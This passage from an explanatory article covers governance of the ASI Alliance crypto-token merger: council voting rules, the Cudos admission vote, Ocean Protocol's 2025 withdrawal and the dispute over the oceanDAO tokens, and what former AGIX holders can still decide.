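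All of this needed the cooperation of the Foundation, which set the strategy and controlled the money. The council addressed some of its recommendations to a future Supervisory Council, but it is unclear whether the community ever elected one.

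## Control under the ASI Alliance and Ocean Protocol's exit

The 2024 merger combined the tokens of SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, but the organizations remained separate, each with its own staff and treasury. Mayer Brown pointed out that they had very few binding obligations to work together. Goertzel became chief executive of the new Alliance, and Fetch.ai founder Humayun Sheikh became its chairman.

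### The council and the company

The founders planned a governing council to guide the shared token network. ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* lists Goertzel and Janet Adams from SingularityNET, Sheikh from Fetch.ai, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy from Ocean. If each organization was meant to have two representatives, Fetch.ai's second is missing from the list.

The number of seats matters because the biggest decisions need two-thirds of the council. Ocean's two members could have blocked these decisions on their own if the council had four members, as Mayer Brown understood in April 2024, or five. With six members, they would have needed a third vote.

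The Alliance also has a legal entity, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, which CryptoRank describes as a Singapore company. Its members are organizations, so holding FET does not make anyone a member. Members can appoint directors to its board, as Ocean did. The board and the council are probably much the same group, since ASI Alliance gives Adams the title "Board Director in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Council". But the directors owe legal duties to the company, while the council's legal standing is much less clear.

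The exact contents of the Alliance's constitution are also unclear. Mayer Brown took its account of the voting rules from the Vision Paper, the Alliance's founding plan. The ASI Alliance index of public documents includes that paper, several governance proposals and dozens of answers about the merger, but no constitution. In 2024, SingularityNET's Supervisory Council worried that holders would approve the constitution without seeing it, and the Alliance seems to have done little since to address that concern.

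### Who decides what

The table combines the rules that Mayer Brown described in 2024 with what the board did in 2025.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| An organization's own staff, strategy and treasury | That organization |
| Whether to hold a token vote on other important matters | The council |
| Suspending the bridge that exchanges old tokens for FET | The company's board |
| New members, more FET or changes to the constitution | Two-thirds of the council and a majority of token holders, followed by ratification by each foundation |

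The board has power over the bridge, which releases FET to people who hand in their old tokens. By closing it, the board could prevent those people from receiving what they were promised in the merger.

Token holders can veto new members, new tokens and constitutional changes, but cannot approve them without the council. The ratification rule also gave each foundation a veto. The SingularityNET Foundation could therefore block a decision on its own, which former AGIX holders could no longer do.

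### Admitting Cudos

The Alliance first used the rule on new members in September 2024, when it proposed to admit Cudos, a cloud computing network that rents out processing power from many providers. ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) set the exchange rate at 112.427 CUDOS for one FET, or 118.344 after a 5% fee. Converting all ten billion CUDOS would create about 88.9 million FET, worth roughly $84 million at the prices used to set the rate. That would raise the planned FET supply by 3.4% and cut the largest possible share for former AGIX holders from 33% to about 32%.

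The fee would be about 4.4 million FET. The Alliance said the fee would cover marketing, research, development, integration and legal costs, but did not say who would decide how to spend it.

The Alliance published the proposal on September 11, and voting ran from September 19 to 24. Holders had eight days between the announcement and the ballot, as they had before the merger vote. Holders of AGIX on Cardano had less time, because only FET holders could vote and the tool for converting their tokens was due to open on September 14, five days before the snapshot.

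People who staked FET on Fetch.ai's blockchain voted there. Those with FET on Ethereum, Cardano or BNB Chain voted through SingularityNET's portal, so the Foundation's side still helped run the ballot. The rules excluded tokens held on exchanges or lent to trading pools. Besides yes and no, voters could choose to abstain, an option that some former AGIX holders had wanted in April.

Cudos was accepted into the ASI Alliance after a community vote, according to an announcement listed by the Alliance. The turnout and the share in favor are unclear, as is how the organizers combined votes from the different blockchains. The Alliance had said that the merger needed majority approval from both the Cudos and Alliance communities, but the proposal set no quorum.

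The token vote on the admission followed the rule. The council probably supported the admission too, since the Alliance itself proposed it, but the proposal mentions neither a council vote nor ratification by the foundations. Both may have happened privately, but then token holders could not check that the Alliance had followed its own rules.

Fetch.ai then held a second vote in October on the software upgrade that would complete the merger, as it explained in *Finalizing the Integration of CUDOS into Fetch.ai's Mainnet and the ASI Alliance* (2024). Only staked FET counts in votes on Fetch.ai's blockchain, so former AGIX holders who kept their FET on Ethereum or Cardano could not vote. By rejecting the upgrade, stakers could have delayed the last stage of a merger that the wider community had already approved.

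The Alliance later proposed to admit a fifth member, the chatbot maker Paal AI. In April 2026 the Alliance named only Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Cudos as its organizations, so Paal apparently never became a full member.

### Ocean leaves

On October 9, 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation removed the directors it had appointed to Superintelligence Alliance Ltd and resigned as a member. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the foundation said it needed independent "tokenomics", meaning its own rules for the supply and use of its token. It planned to spend some of the profits from its technology on buying back OCEAN, and it invited exchanges to consider relisting the token.

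The remaining directors replied in ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*. Their preliminary view was that Ocean was in "apparent breach" of its contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. They suspended the conversion bridge until Ocean clarified its intentions and the board reached a final decision. They also took legal advice on winning compensation for the "ASI Community".

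The board blamed Ocean for material financial harm, including a fall in the token's price. Fetch.ai had earlier said that the changes would not materially affect the market, CryptoRank reported. FET fell by more than 10% again when Fetch.ai pressed ahead with legal action, according to The Defiant's *FET Drops Over 10% as Fetchai Pushes Legal Action Against Ocean Protocol*. It would therefore be difficult to work out how much of the loss Ocean caused.

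The board also asked its lawyers whether the community could decide what to do with 110 million FET not yet claimed through the bridge. One option was to burn (permanently destroy) them. BeInCrypto reported that about 270 million OCEAN remained unconverted, which would have become about 117 million FET at the merger rate. The 110 million FET were therefore probably set aside for holders who had not yet converted, and CryptoRank counted around 37,000 such holders.

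FET holders would have had a conflict of interest in this community decision. They stood to gain from burning tokens meant for others, because that would have made their own FET scarcer. The board did not say whether people who still held OCEAN would get a vote.

Token holders don't appear to have voted on any of the steps in October. Ocean's foundation decided to leave, and Sheikh complained that it had done so unilaterally and without warning. The board decided to suspend the bridge and look into legal claims. A member could leave just by giving notice, although admitting one required a token vote. That may be unavoidable, because an organization can hardly be forced to stay. But that reasoning doesn't apply to suspending the bridge, which affected thousands of OCEAN holders who had played no part in Ocean's decision.

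When Ocean left the Alliance and withdrew its directors, it could not undo the token merger because holders had already converted 81% of all OCEAN into about 495 million FET. Whoever owns those tokens can still vote on the Alliance's affairs.

### Whose tokens were they?

The dispute soon centered on a much larger block of tokens. According to the ASI Alliance's undated open note *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean created these 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, in 2023 "for community incentives" and put them in a multisig wallet. In the 2024 Vision Paper, all three founding projects agreed that around 700 million OCEAN would continue to fund community incentives after the merger.

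According to Ocean, a separate collective called oceanDAO held the community's tokens. In June 2025, oceanDAO set up a Cayman Islands entity, Ocean Expeditions, and transferred its assets to it. Pon, one of Ocean's two representatives in the Alliance, was the entity's sole director. On July 1, 661 million OCEAN from the community wallet was converted into about 286 million FET. That was more than a tenth of the planned supply, and more than the SingularityNET Foundation would receive for its share of the Phase Two tokens.

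Sheikh accused Ocean of converting community rewards for its own benefit. He said that, in his opinion, this would count as a "rug pull" (crypto slang for founders running off with investors' money) if Ocean had done it as a standalone project. He offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the signers of oceanDAO's wallet and show their connections to Ocean's foundation. Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces tokens on public blockchains, collected these posts and Ocean's replies.

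Bubblemaps traced the tokens, and Unchained reported that by October 14 nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a broker that arranges large private trades. This is good evidence that somebody moved the tokens and probably meant to sell many of them, but weaker evidence of what they sold or who kept the money. Bubblemaps nevertheless stated on its case page that Ocean had sold over $100 million worth. Ocean said Ocean Expeditions had raised about $22.4 million, and the tracing alone cannot explain the difference.

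Ocean denied taking anything. It said its foundation did not control oceanDAO, that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and that oceanDAO had never been a party to the merger agreement. Pon also denied that it was wrong to divide the treasury among 30 wallets.

Ocean may be right about the contract. If oceanDAO never signed the agreement, the Alliance would need another basis for claiming oceanDAO's tokens, and the Vision Paper's promise about how they would be used did not make the Alliance their owner. But Ocean's defense also makes it harder to see how the tokens belonged to a community. They belonged to a company-like entity whose only director was an Ocean co-founder, and a small group held the keys.

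In its note, the Alliance asked Ocean who had chosen the keyholders and when they would next face election, who ultimately owned Ocean Expeditions, and whether any community vote had authorized the conversion or the later sales. It also proposed a review by neutral contributors and a plan to return decisions about the remaining funds to token holders.

SingularityNET would have struggled with some of the same questions. In 2024 the Foundation's finance department still held keys to every program's wallet, and SingularityNET's community did not elect its keyholders either. An important difference is that nobody has shown that the Foundation moved those funds out of SingularityNET or used them for something else.

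### After the split

On October 23, 2025, Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the 286 million FET. Some news outlets, including bitbank, reported this as a settlement. The Japanese headline of bitbank's *Fetch.aiとOcean Protocol、1億2,000万ドル相当のFETトークン返還で合意* refers to an agreement, but the article describes only an offer that Sheikh still had to send to Ocean. Four days later Ocean insisted that the tokens were not the Alliance's property, so the two sides had not settled by then. The Alliance's open note mentioned "ongoing legal processes", but it is unclear how those ended or whether the bridge reopened.

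SingularityNET stayed in the Alliance. In April 2026 the ASI Alliance listed its leaders as Goertzel, Sheikh, Adams and Matt Hawkins, the founder of Cudos. If those four also make up the council, SingularityNET has half the seats and can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. However, the Alliance has not kept all its records up to date, and a month later its governance page still named Pon and McConaghy as Ocean's representatives.

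In September 2026 an attacker used signing keys from the Alliance's projects to steal from Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and the spin-off NuNet, making about $2.25 million. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reported that the attacker took 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge and created 900 million AGIX through SingularityNET's bridge. Investigators warned that most of the signing keys had not been changed. Nothing suggests that the SingularityNET bridge was the one the board had suspended. The theft showed that anyone with the right keys could create AGIX, regardless of how token holders had voted.

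### What AGIX holders can still decide

| Matter | AGIX holders before the merger | Former AGIX holders now |
|---|---|---|
| Joining with other projects | Their own vote, with 65% needed | Part of the FET vote; the council must also agree |
| Creating more tokens | Their own vote, which was advisory in 2021 | Part of the FET vote; the council must also agree |
| Dividing up SingularityNET's tokens | Their own vote, with 65% needed | No clear procedure |
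| SingularityNET's strategy and leaders | A vote only if the Foundation called one | No clear procedure |
| Suspending the bridge or suing a former member | Did not arise | No vote |

AGIX holders had limited power before the merger, but the Foundation did have to win over a majority of SingularityNET's own voters, who could have embarrassed it by voting no. The Supervisory Council wrote in the SingularityNET Blueprint that sharing control of discretionary funds is fairly easy, but on major strategy "community involvement is not always welcome."

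Former AGIX holders have gained a say in who joins the Alliance and whether it creates more FET, but they can now be outvoted by people with no interest in SingularityNET. Those who never converted their AGIX could not vote on admitting Cudos. The Foundation kept its treasury and its place in the Alliance's leadership, and under the 2024 plan it can refuse to ratify decisions that token holders have approved.
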